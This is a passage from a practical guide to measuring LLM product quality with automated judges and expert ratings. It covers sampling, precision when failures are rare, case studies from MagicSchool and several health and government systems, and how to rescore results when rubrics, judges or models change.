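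The correction of Lee and colleagues still works when the rated answers have a different pass rate from the answers the team wants to know about, whereas the combined estimate becomes biased. But the correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same for both sets of answers, and they may not be. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made it appear 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 with another. The uncorrected scores were closer to the truth. Both judges were particularly bad at spotting Gemma 3's wrong answers, so a team comparing two models should measure a judge's error rates separately for each model.

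### Which answers should the expert rate?

The specialist should rate randomly chosen answers to estimate a pass rate, but reading suspected failures is a more productive way to find problems. In the example, three-quarters of the answers that the judge fails are really bad, so 40 such answers would include about 30 bad ones, compared with eight in a random sample of the same size.

But those 40 ratings would be useless for estimating the pass rate. The specialist would pass about 25% of the 40 outputs and the judge would pass none, so the combined estimate would be 80% + 25%, or about 105%.

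A team can do both jobs at once if it keeps track of how it chose each answer. Suppose the judge has passed 1,600 of the 2,000 answers and failed 400. The specialist rates a random 20 from each group, passing 19 of the first 20 and five of the second. Simply adding these up gives 24 out of 40, or 60%. This is much too low, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only a fifth of the answers. Each rated answer in the first group represents 80 answers, and each in the second represents 20, so the weighted pass rate is:

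(19 × 80 + 5 × 20)/2,000 = 81%

The margin is about nine points, slightly narrower than with 40 purely random ratings, and the specialist has seen 16 bad answers instead of eight. The judge's error rates need the same weights. The judge caught 15 of the 16 bad answers, but those 15 represent 300 answers and the one it missed represents 80. Its weighted specificity is therefore 300/380, or 79%, compared with 94% unweighted.

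These weights work only when the team knows each answer's chance of selection. That chance is unknown for an answer that a developer picked because it looked odd, so the team should leave that answer out of the estimate.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how best to divide an expert's time between groups of outputs. In one example, the judge predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 outputs and poorly for the other half. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best split requires 94, about two-thirds of them from the half the judge predicts poorly, while a bad split requires 195. The best splits in Kim's examples saved at most about 13% of the ratings compared with sampling both halves at the same rate, so plain random sampling is good enough for most teams unless they also want the expert to see more failures.

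### Ratings that have already tuned the judge

Suppose the developers revise the prompt until the judge agrees with the specialist on 39 of the 40 answers. The judge may still agree on only 90% of new answers. If the team uses the same 40 ratings for the combined estimate, it will calculate a margin of error of about five points when the real one is closer to ten. The correction will also be too small because the prompt has been fitted to those answers, so most of the judge's bias will remain in the estimate.

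The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires predictions from a system that did not learn from the rated cases. Arawjo applies this requirement even to informal tuning, such as glancing at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt. Teams can use old ratings for tuning, but they need new ones for the estimate.

If the specialist can give only two hours, the team could use 20 ratings to tune the judge and 20 for the estimate. If the judge still agrees with the specialist 90% of the time after tuning, the margin of the combined estimate grows from 10 points to 14. The split gives a smaller margin than using all 40 ratings for the estimate only if tuning raises agreement above about 95%, which is a lot to expect from 20 examples.

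In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a less wasteful approach for models that learn from labelled data. They train several versions of the model, each without some of the labelled cases, and use the omitted cases to correct that version. This could work when a program optimises the judge's prompt. It is harder when a developer writes the prompt, because a developer who has read all 40 ratings can't keep the omitted ones from influencing it.

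### When the expert's criteria move halfway

After 20 answers, the specialist decides that an answer need not mention the itemised receipt if it links to the page that does. The specialist passes 14 of the first 20 answers and 18 of the last 20. The total is still 32 out of 40, but that 80% is an average of 70% under the old standard and 90% under the new one, so it doesn't estimate the pass rate under either. More ratings would only make the average more precise.

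None of the statistical methods above can correct for this. Kim states that the framework doesn't address inconsistent human raters, and Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled any disagreements. The team also can't reliably detect the change from the pass rates, because with 20 answers in each half, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points. The specialist has to write down when a criterion changes and the new wording.

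The order of rating can also distort the comparison. If the specialist rates the old version of the assistant first and becomes more lenient before rating the new one, the product will seem to have improved even if it hasn't. Mixing responses from both versions in random order, without labels, prevents this.

Once the specialist has settled on the new rule, regrading the first 20 answers is better than discarding their ratings, which would leave 18 passes out of 20 and a margin of about 13 points. A more lenient rule can only turn fails into passes, so the specialist needs to reread only the six answers that failed in the first half, which would take 18 minutes. If the rule had become stricter, the specialist would need to reread only the 14 passes.

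The developers can leave the judge on its old rubric for now. As long as all 40 expert ratings follow the new rule, the combined estimate will correct for the difference, although lower agreement between the judge and the experts will widen the margin of error. If the developers update the rubric instead, they have to rerun the judge on all 2,040 answers.

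## What changes once the product is in use?

Before release, a team mostly looks for failures common enough to appear in a few dozen outputs. Once it has fixed those, the remaining failures are usually rarer. After release, the number of outputs also grows to thousands or millions, too many for people to read, so teams often use an automated judge to choose which ones a person sees.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

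Suppose a product generates 100,000 outputs in a month, and 100 of them are failures. The judge catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 good outputs, which adds 999 false alarms. Someone who reads all 1,099 flagged outputs will find that only about one in eleven is a real failure.

Precision is the share of flags that are real. If *c* is the share of failures that the judge catches, *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and *r* is the share of outputs that are failures, then:

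precision = *cr*/(*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

The table shows the precision of this same judge as failures become rarer.

| Real failures per 100,000 outputs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 950 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A judge that worked well in early trials can therefore start to raise mostly false alarms because the product has improved. A less accurate judge has this problem even when failures are fairly common. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a genuine one.

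When reading time is short, a judge that misses some failures can be more useful than one that catches them all. At three minutes each, the 1,099 flags from the judge that catches every failure would take 55 hours to read. An analyst with seven and a half hours could read 150 of them and would find about 14 failures. A second judge catches half the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs, so it raises about 150 flags, of which 50 are real. The analyst can read all of these in the same time and find more than three times as many failures.

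Reading outputs at random instead would take too long. The analyst would have to read about 3,000 outputs, or 150 hours' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 100 failures. For the same reason, it is hard to measure how many rare failures a judge misses in live use.

### The flood of flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, chatbots and writing feedback, and handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe how false alarms overwhelmed the company's analysts and how the team responded.

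The study covers 21 automated judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, giving excessive praise, or stopping mid-sentence. The judges grade past outputs, and analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product. A separate system alerts teachers immediately when a student enters something worrying.

Over six months, the company's LLM judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. The team had a second model recheck all of these failures, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some, so the exact number of false alarms is unknown. If it was right about them all, about one in 300 evaluations found a real failure. One judge also caused a false alarm when its model changed and its pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

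### Three remedies

The team set 16 of the 21 judges to regrade an output that fails, using the same model and rubric each time. The program stops at the first pass, so most outputs need only one run. An output enters the main queue only if it fails all three to five runs. If it fails at first and then passes, the program records it as a lower-priority case.

The team also chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements about tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on checks of structure and mathematics. One judge uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

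Finally, the team softened most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures would count. It edited ten to pass anything debatable and six to pass faults confined to one part of a response. In eleven, it replaced checklists that failed a response on any single item with a judgement of the whole response. Long checklists produce false alarms because each item is another chance for a mistake. If a judge wrongly fails good responses on each of ten items 1% of the time, independently, it will fail almost 10% of good responses overall (1 − 0.99^10).

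The rubric for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or agreement, combines all three kinds of edit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a response fail | Any one of four faults | One of the four faults, if the judge can quote it, it is obvious on a careful first reading, and it dominates the response |
| When praise is excessive | Three or more phrases of praise close together | Five or more close together, clearly excessive before the judge counts them, and displacing educational content |
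| If the judge has to search sentence by sentence to reach the number | No rule | Pass |

The other three faults are opening with empty approval; giving hollow praise for a question or confirming something false; and giving up a correct opinion under pressure. Under the old rubric, praise was a fault only when it was clearly excessive, but the judge failed responses based on the count alone.

The invented responses below show the effect of the change. In each, a chatbot comments on a student's paragraph about the First World War. The verdicts follow from the wording of the rubrics.

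| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Great start! You explain both causes clearly, and I love your first sentence. Now add a date to support the second cause." | Fail | Pass, because the praise comes with specific advice |
| "Wonderful! So creative! You're a natural historian! This is brilliant! I'm amazed! Keep going!" | Fail | Fail, because there is nothing but praise |
| "You're right, the war did end in 1917," after the student has insisted on that date, followed by four useful suggestions | Fail | Probably pass, because the suggestions dominate |

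The first response is the kind of false alarm the team wanted to remove. The third shows a risk of applying the same condition to different faults. A little unearned praise does no harm in a useful answer, but a single false statement can mislead a student even in an otherwise good one. MagicSchool's judge for factual errors might catch this error. Before softening a rubric, a team should consider whether a single instance of each fault is enough to cause harm.

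### Did the remedies work?

The team tested its changes on two sets of synthetic cases. The first is a benchmark of 2,482 prompts designed to be risky, with answers from Sonnet 4.5, which the team used to measure how often the judges raise flags. The second contains 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. In one of these failures, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the response comments only on the essay.

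| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Share of severe failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

Two judges, one for shallow answers and one for typical AI writing habits, raised 2,443 of the 4,002 original flags and four after the changes. The sycophancy judge's flags fell from eight to none.

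The fall in false alarms on these prompts is too large to be due to chance. But the team repeatedly compared versions of its judges on the same benchmark and preferred those that raised fewer flags. It held out no cases for a final test, so the judges would probably raise more false alarms on new prompts. Twelve of the 21 judges also use the model that wrote the benchmark's answers, which may make them less likely to flag those answers.

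Precision may be lower in live use, where real failures are probably rarer. If real failures were a tenth as common, the judges would flag about four of them for every 45 false alarms, and precision would be 9%. But ordinary outputs may cause fewer false alarms than risky ones, in which case precision would be higher than that. The team would have to check a sample of live flags to measure it.

The increase in real failures found, from 24 to 43, is less certain. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original 4,002. If only 1% of the dismissed flags were real, the old judges found 64 failures, more than the new ones did. Thirty of the 43 later failures were malformed or cut-off answers. The old judges for those two faults had raised 62 flags and may well have caught many of the same answers, in which case 24 looks too low.

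The judges caught every severe failure partly because the team rejected any version of a critical judge, such as the one for student safety, that missed one. For most kinds of failure, the team also included only cases that both people and several LLM judges agreed were bad, which left out the cases most likely to divide the judges. A perfect score on 12 cases is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

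Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that neither set measures how many moderate failures the judges miss. The results also exclude five judges that checked whether a product had followed its instructions. The best versions of these five still flagged 2% to 21% of the benchmark, and the team did not consider them ready to use.

### What repeated runs can lose

Suppose a judge catches each real failure 90% of the time. If five runs are independent, the chance that all five catch a given failure is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Requiring all five to agree would miss about 41 of every 100 real failures, compared with 10 for a single run.

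MagicSchool's results suggest that the runs are far from independent. When the team ran three critical judges three times instead of once, without editing their rubrics, flags fell by about 40%. If each good output had an independent 1% chance of failing on each run, requiring all three runs to fail would have removed almost every false alarm (0.01³ is one in a million). The judges must have failed many of the same outputs each time.

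The judge probably also catches many of the same real failures each time. Suppose it always catches 80 out of 100 real failures and has a 50% chance of catching each of the other 20.

| Runs that must all fail | Caught if every failure has a 90% chance on each run | Caught if 80 always fail and 20 have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 83 |
| 5 | 59 | 81 |

Fewer failures are lost in the second case, but all of them are outputs on which the judge gives inconsistent verdicts. MagicSchool's set of severe failures contains few such outputs, so it can't be used to detect the loss.

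Repeated runs also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. This may be why the improvement came mainly from rubric edits, according to the team's records. For example, the reading-level judge used only one run, and the share of the benchmark it flagged fell from 11.28% to zero.

A team could measure the loss by running a judge five times on known failures, including moderate ones, and counting the fails for each. If many get only three or four, the team could require three fails out of five instead of all five. In the example with independent runs, that would catch 99% of failures. The team has to let all five runs finish to get these counts. MagicSchool's program stops at the first pass, so an output that would fail four runs out of five has a 20% chance of passing on the first run, with no fails recorded.

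### What matters, or what analysts have time to read?

A rubric can become more lenient because the team has learned which faults matter, or because nobody has time to read about the others. Rohlfs and colleagues describe analysts' attention as the limiting resource and want flags that would lead to a product change.

Some of the softening clearly brought the rubrics closer to what matters. Flagging warm, specific feedback wastes an analyst's time, and so does a judge that labels 55% of answers shallow without showing which are worth fixing. A former classroom teacher led the work on the judges. The team also rejected versions with good numbers if the rubric no longer described the failure in a way that product and safety staff would defend.

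But the team that softened the rubrics also used its own view of what should fail to decide which of the old flags were false alarms, so the rise in precision can't show whether its standard became better or just more lenient. If half the answers really are a little shallow, that is an important finding about the product, and the new judge would miss it because it flags three answers instead of 1,358.

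Teachers from outside the company could help settle this. The team could give them 60 random cases from the roughly 2,000 that only the old judges flagged, and ask which ones they would want fixed. The teachers should not know the verdicts or how many flags the analysts can handle. If they choose none, the true share is probably below 5%, although that could still mean nearly 100 cases. If they choose 15, the new rubrics are passing many faults that matter to teachers.

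Softened rubrics work better for choosing what analysts read than for measuring how good the product is. MagicSchool could also run a stricter rubric for shallowness on a random sample each month and track the percentage flagged, without sending individual flags to anyone. It would need teachers to grade some of the sample to interpret that percentage.

### When a missed failure costs more than a false alarm

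Stanford Medicine made the opposite choice in one part of ChatEHR, a system that lets staff use LLMs with patients' records. One of its automated tasks flags patients who may have developed an infection after surgery, and trained reviewers check those patients. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital designed this task to miss few infections and set a target of only 10% for the share of flags that are correct.

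These flags point to patients instead of faulty outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. If checking a patient takes five minutes, reviewers spend 50 minutes for each infection they find. That is worthwhile if missing an infection costs more than 50 minutes of a reviewer's time. In general, a flag is worth reading when:

precision × cost of a missed failure > cost of reading the flag

A team with several judges can therefore accept more false alarms from some than from others. For MagicSchool, a precision of 5% might be acceptable for a judge that checks student safety but not for one that checks for typical AI writing habits.

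Doctors can also ask ChatEHR open-ended questions, and Stanford found that benchmarks could not cover everything they would ask. After the launch in September 2025, the team used an LLM to check the summaries in a 10% sample of conversations against the patients' records. The average was 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, compared with 2.49 during the pilot. Quality apparently did not decline after launch, but any mistakes by the LLM checking the summaries would affect these counts.

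A lack of flags can also mean the monitoring is broken. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated gate failed none of 100 simulated conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

The judge had flagged many problems of this kind. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

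Some failures are visible only across several messages. In one of the scenarios, a customer with items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order. A judge has to check the cart for dairy to detect the danger. Many of MagicSchool's judges evaluate a single response, which keeps costs down, but a judge without the earlier messages can't detect whether a chatbot has changed its answer under pressure.

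A team can test for these problems by running known failures through the whole monitoring system and checking that an alert reaches a person. This test won't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so experts still need to read some of the outputs the judge accepts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians do this.

### Requiring more evidence as use grows

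Duke University's health system requires more testing of a saved task as more people use it. Its LLM product, Scout, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Clinicians can save an instruction, such as a template for a discharge summary, as a task to reuse. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages for these tasks.

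| Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| One | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patients' cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, also covering safety, with results sent to a central team |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks, with serious findings reported to a governance group |

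The early stages can eliminate poor tasks but cannot rule out rare faults. With five cases, a success rate above 85% requires passing all five, and a task that works only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of doing that. A fault that occurs in 2% of outputs has a 55% chance of not appearing in 30 runs. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary found that Scout occasionally misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only someone familiar with clinical notes could spot the error. The team instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. The team added this rule to the discharge task first and later to the instructions behind every answer, so the fix applied to all users.

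In May, the team found that part of Scout's search could fail after the program had checked for evidence, so Scout could answer without evidence for its claims. The team moved the check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests that run before every release. It also built an error-reporting form into the product, because informal reports took too long to sort as use grew.

By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved tasks 15,322 times, but only two tasks had approval for use across the health system. Saved tasks made up 19% of all use. For most of the rest, clinicians typed their own instructions, so safety depended heavily on whether they checked the citations. The study covers only 29 days after the system-wide launch and has no complete record of incidents, so it can't show how often clinicians missed an error.

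### Products that still fail often

Some products go into use while failures are still common. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% before the wider release. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of a question. At 90% accuracy, a judge that caught every inaccurate answer and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones would have a precision of 92%.

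The same product can also have rare failures. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and its safeguards stopped them all. That result is still compatible with up to about 0.6% of such attacks succeeding, and new kinds of attack could succeed more often. A modest random sample is enough to track incomplete answers, but catching rare successful attacks requires continuous monitoring. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team combines expert review of conversation logs with live monitoring that sends possible problems to people.

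The Home Office uses another LLM tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. In its pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. All asylum caseworkers had access to the tool from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot. Open Rights Group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but it based the report on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Checking 0.3% of summaries is consistent with a minister's promise to Parliament in April that expert testing would continue after rollout, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

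Whether checking 0.3% of the summaries is enough to estimate the error rate depends on how many summaries there are. If there were 10,000, experts would have checked 30, and the margin of error around a rate of 9% would be about ten percentage points. With 100,000 summaries and 300 checks, it would be about three points. But even a precise estimate would not help an applicant whose summary leaves out part of the interview. Someone has to find that error before the official decides the claim, and a caseworker who reads only the summary can't see what is missing.

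## How can results be compared when the rubric, judge or model changes?

A team that runs a product for a year will probably edit its prompts, move to a newer model, revise the rubric and replace the automated judge. It will also add test cases as users find new ways to make the product fail. Any of these can change the score, because a score depends on the product, the test cases, the rubric and the judge.

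Suppose version 1 of the company-policy assistant passes 82% of 200 test questions. The developers then improve it, while the HR specialist tightens the rubric. An answer must now link to the relevant policy page and must not suggest that employees can claim for alcohol. Version 2 passes 76% under the new rubric, so it seems worse than version 1.

The team still has version 1's answers and grades them under the new rubric, where 68% pass. Version 2 is therefore 8 points better than version 1 by the same standard. The stricter rubric lowered version 1's score by 14 points (82 − 68), which hid the improvement.

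Grading version 2 under the old rubric as well shows where the improvement came from.

| | Old rubric | New rubric | Effect of the new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 82% | 68% | −14 points |
| Version 2 | 85% | 76% | −9 points |
| Improvement | +3 points | +8 points | |

Most of the gain came from meeting the new requirements, perhaps because version 2 adds links. The table also shows that the rubric lowered version 1's score more than version 2's, so its effect depends on the version being scored.

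The 8-point improvement still has a margin of error. If version 2 passes 30 questions that version 1 failed and fails 14 that version 1 passed, the margin is 1.96 × √(44 − 16²/200)/200, or about 6.4 points. The improvement is probably real but could be less than 2 points.

### What the team has to keep

Rescoring requires the answers version 1 originally gave, because running it again may produce different answers, or be impossible if the provider has withdrawn its model. With each answer, the team should keep the question, the retrieved passages, the verdict on each criterion, and the policy text from that date. The old policy text shows that an answer giving the meal limit as €40 was correct at the time, even if the limit later rises to €45.

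For each test run, the team should record the date, the product's prompt, model version and settings, the full rubric, and the judge's model and prompt. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends storing versions of prompts, code and test data together. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets a team confirm that two runs used identical test cases.

### Comparing only unchanged criteria

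*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a standard record for each round of changes, including rounds that don't lead to a release. Each card lists the model, prompt, rubric, judge, scores and release decision, with reasons for the choices. The framework treats a revised rubric as a changed measuring instrument, so teams can compare rounds only on the qualities that carried over unchanged. This avoids regrading, but the comparison leaves out new requirements, which may be the ones the team cares about most.

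The main example is Redo.io, a nonprofit whose product helps Californian defence lawyers present evidence of racial disparities in sentencing. Ordinary code calculates the statistics, and an LLM explains them in a report. All nine dimensions carried over from the first round to the second, and the average score the judge gave rose by 0.21, to 0.92 out of 1.

About four-fifths of that rise came from three dimensions that measured whether the report took sample size into account. The judge gave almost every report full marks on these, while three experts gave an average of 0.80. The experts' overall average rose by only 0.10, and their agreement was barely better than chance. Even the experts' rise is hard to interpret, because the paper also describes the first round as having no human review.

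A fair comparison therefore requires the rubric's wording, the experts' reading of it, the judge and the test cases all to stay the same. Even a fair comparison would not explain the gain, because the team had revised the prompt and the background material and selected the model again. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that a card can't show which change was responsible.

### When the judge changes

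MagicSchool's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a vendor upgraded the model behind its factual-accuracy judge. Rohlfs and colleagues report that the team took considerable time to confirm that the product had not deteriorated. Rerunning the judge on saved outputs would make this much quicker. If the new judge fails most of 20 answers that the old one passed last week, the measurement has changed.

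Replacing a judge model with a newer version can shift scores, and smaller shifts are harder to notice. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a 1,000-point scale. Average scores shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Scoring the same 20 essays with both models would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

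A school that switched its grading model from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. Adjusting each model's scores to match human grades on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most trials. The adjustment doesn't correct mistakes about individual essays. With one judge, 26% of essays were still wrongly passed or failed at a 600-point pass mark.

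Adjusting scores can't correct for some changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals and found a different problem in each pair.

| Change in the judge | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes stricter or more lenient overall | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores using a fixed set of outputs |
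| It ranks outputs differently | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| It stops telling outputs apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read only a few of its explanations might have thought it was working well.

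Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed set of outputs before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls to the model. The test is better at detecting a problem than at measuring its size. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the two models placed 12.5% of the 48 test proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off. On a larger set, the figure was 33%, and adjusting the scores reduced it to 19%.

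A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases as judges. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a reliable improvement.

If the judge and rubric both change, the team can still measure the product's improvement by rescoring version 1 with the new judge and new rubric. Also scoring version 1 with the new judge and old rubric separates the effect of the judge from that of the rubric. Suppose version 1 scores 82% with the old judge and old rubric, 79% with the new judge and old rubric, and 68% with both new. Changing the judge lowered the score by 3 points, and changing the rubric lowered it by another 11. If version 2 scores 76% with the new judge and new rubric, the product has improved by 8 points.

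Rescoring old outputs with the new judge is safer than relying on continued access to the old one. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, which then refused all 12 of the essays used to check it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on newer, stronger responses graded older responses about as well as judges trained on the older ones. But they were less accurate on older responses than on newer ones, so a person should check a few of the new verdicts.

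### When the product's model changes

Teams sometimes keep an old model because a new one breaks their product. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, evaluations and the code around an agent can "lock onto specific model behaviors". At least one team they interviewed ran older models alongside newer ones for this reason. Teams that had fine-tuned a model also had to retrain it when its version changed.

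Keeping the old model gives a team time to adapt, but the team then has two systems to test, and the provider may eventually withdraw one. Before rejecting a new model, developers should read the answers that failed. For example, a code check that looks for "within 30 days" will fail the equally good answer "no later than 30 days after you return". The team should then repair the check and rerun it on both models' saved answers.

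### A prompt that helped one task and harmed another

Changing only the prompt can also have mixed effects. Commey tested whether general advice, such as following the requested format and citing sources, improves prompts that developers wrote for particular tasks. The experiment used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks: extracting details into JSON, answering questions from supplied sources, and following instructions. Code graded the replies, and a case passed only if it met every check.

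In the original tests, the generic prompt raised Llama 3's pass rate on instruction-following from 53% to 67%. It lowered the rate from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93% to 80% on retrieval. Each difference came from only two cases.

Commey later expanded the tests to 30 cases per task and five versions of the prompt. The table shows how many cases passed with the original prompt and with two of the generic additions.

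| Task | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, full generic prompt | Qwen 2.5, original | Qwen 2.5, generic rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0 | 28 | 4 | 22 |
| Retrieval | 19 | 16 | 26 | 9 |
| Instruction-following | 20 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Total out of 90 | 39 | 68 | 50 | 48 |

The generic prompt used to harm Llama 3's extraction and now greatly improves it, most likely because the test changed. The original check accepted JSON with other text around it, while the new one requires the reply to contain only JSON. With its original prompt, Llama 3 passed all 20 extraction cases under the old check but none of the expanded set of 30, which includes those 20, under the new one. Anyone comparing the scores without reading the checks might have concluded that the model had stopped working.

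An average can hide large changes on individual tasks. Qwen 2.5's total fell only from 50 to 48, but it passed 18 more extraction cases and 17 fewer retrieval cases. A team whose product answers questions from documents would have released a much worse version if it had looked only at the total. Llama 3's loss of three retrieval cases is much weaker evidence of a decline, because a different set of 30 cases might have shown no loss.

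One version of the prompt told the models to preserve each task's format and use only the supplied sources. Llama 3 still passed only 16 retrieval cases with that version, so careful wording did not remove the need for testing.

The experiment shows that such trade-offs can happen but doesn't measure how often. Both models are small and old, each case ran once, and software generated many of the cases from templates. Commey also wrote all the prompts and checks. The retrieval checks looked for citation marks and expected words but did not test whether the sources supported the answer.

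### Reading a regression set

A regression set would catch Qwen's retrieval losses before release if the team reported each task separately and set a minimum score for each. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. The most useful result is often the list of cases that used to pass and now fail, because developers can read those answers and look for a common cause.

Some failures will be due to chance. If each of 200 cases has a 98% chance of passing, about four will fail per run on average, and 98% of runs will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.98^200). Blocking a release after any failure would block nearly every release. The team can instead rerun each failed case five times. A case that still passes 98% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing three or more of the five reruns, so that many failures are good evidence that something has broken.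 If a fault could seriously harm someone, even one failure deserves investigation.

Adding cases changes the test too. Suppose version 2 still passes 152 of the original 200 questions but passes 20 of 50 difficult new questions taken from complaints. Its pass rate falls from 76% to 69%, although the product is the same. The team should report the new cases separately until it has run the previous version on them. MagicSchool kept its benchmark fixed for this reason when it compared versions of its judges.

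### Freezing the rubric or revising it

A frozen rubric makes scores easy to compare and prevents a team from changing the standard to suit its latest version. But it also preserves the rubric's mistakes. The policy assistant's old rubric, for example, would continue to pass answers that encourage employees to claim for wine. Since people often discover criteria by reading outputs, a rubric frozen early can also miss criteria that the team discovers later.

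If the specialist changes a few words of the rubric every week, no two monthly scores follow the same standard, and regrading everything after each change would take too many hours. Developers may also prefer revisions that favour the version they want to release, so they should agree on the rubric's wording before they see the new version's scores.

A team can compromise by keeping a core of the rubric fixed and revising the rest on set dates. The core contains what the product must never do and a few lasting requirements, such as stating the correct amount and deadline. The team reports the core score separately. It collects proposed changes to the rest and introduces them together, perhaps with each release, recording the new wording, the reason and the date. However, a newly discovered danger should go into the rubric immediately.

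Each time the team revises the rubric, it regrades only the old answers that the new wording could affect. If 30 of the 200 questions concern meals or entertainment, the specialist can check those answers against the alcohol rule in 90 minutes, at three minutes each, instead of ten hours for all 200. The specialist could then spend another half hour checking ten of the remaining answers, chosen at random, to test the assumption that the rule doesn't affect them. A code check can look for missing links in all 200 answers without the specialist.

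The team can't add up improvements measured under different rubrics. A gain of 8 points under the March rubric and 3 under the June rubric does not amount to 11 points under either. To find out how much the product has improved since version 1, the team has to grade version 1's saved answers under the June rubric.
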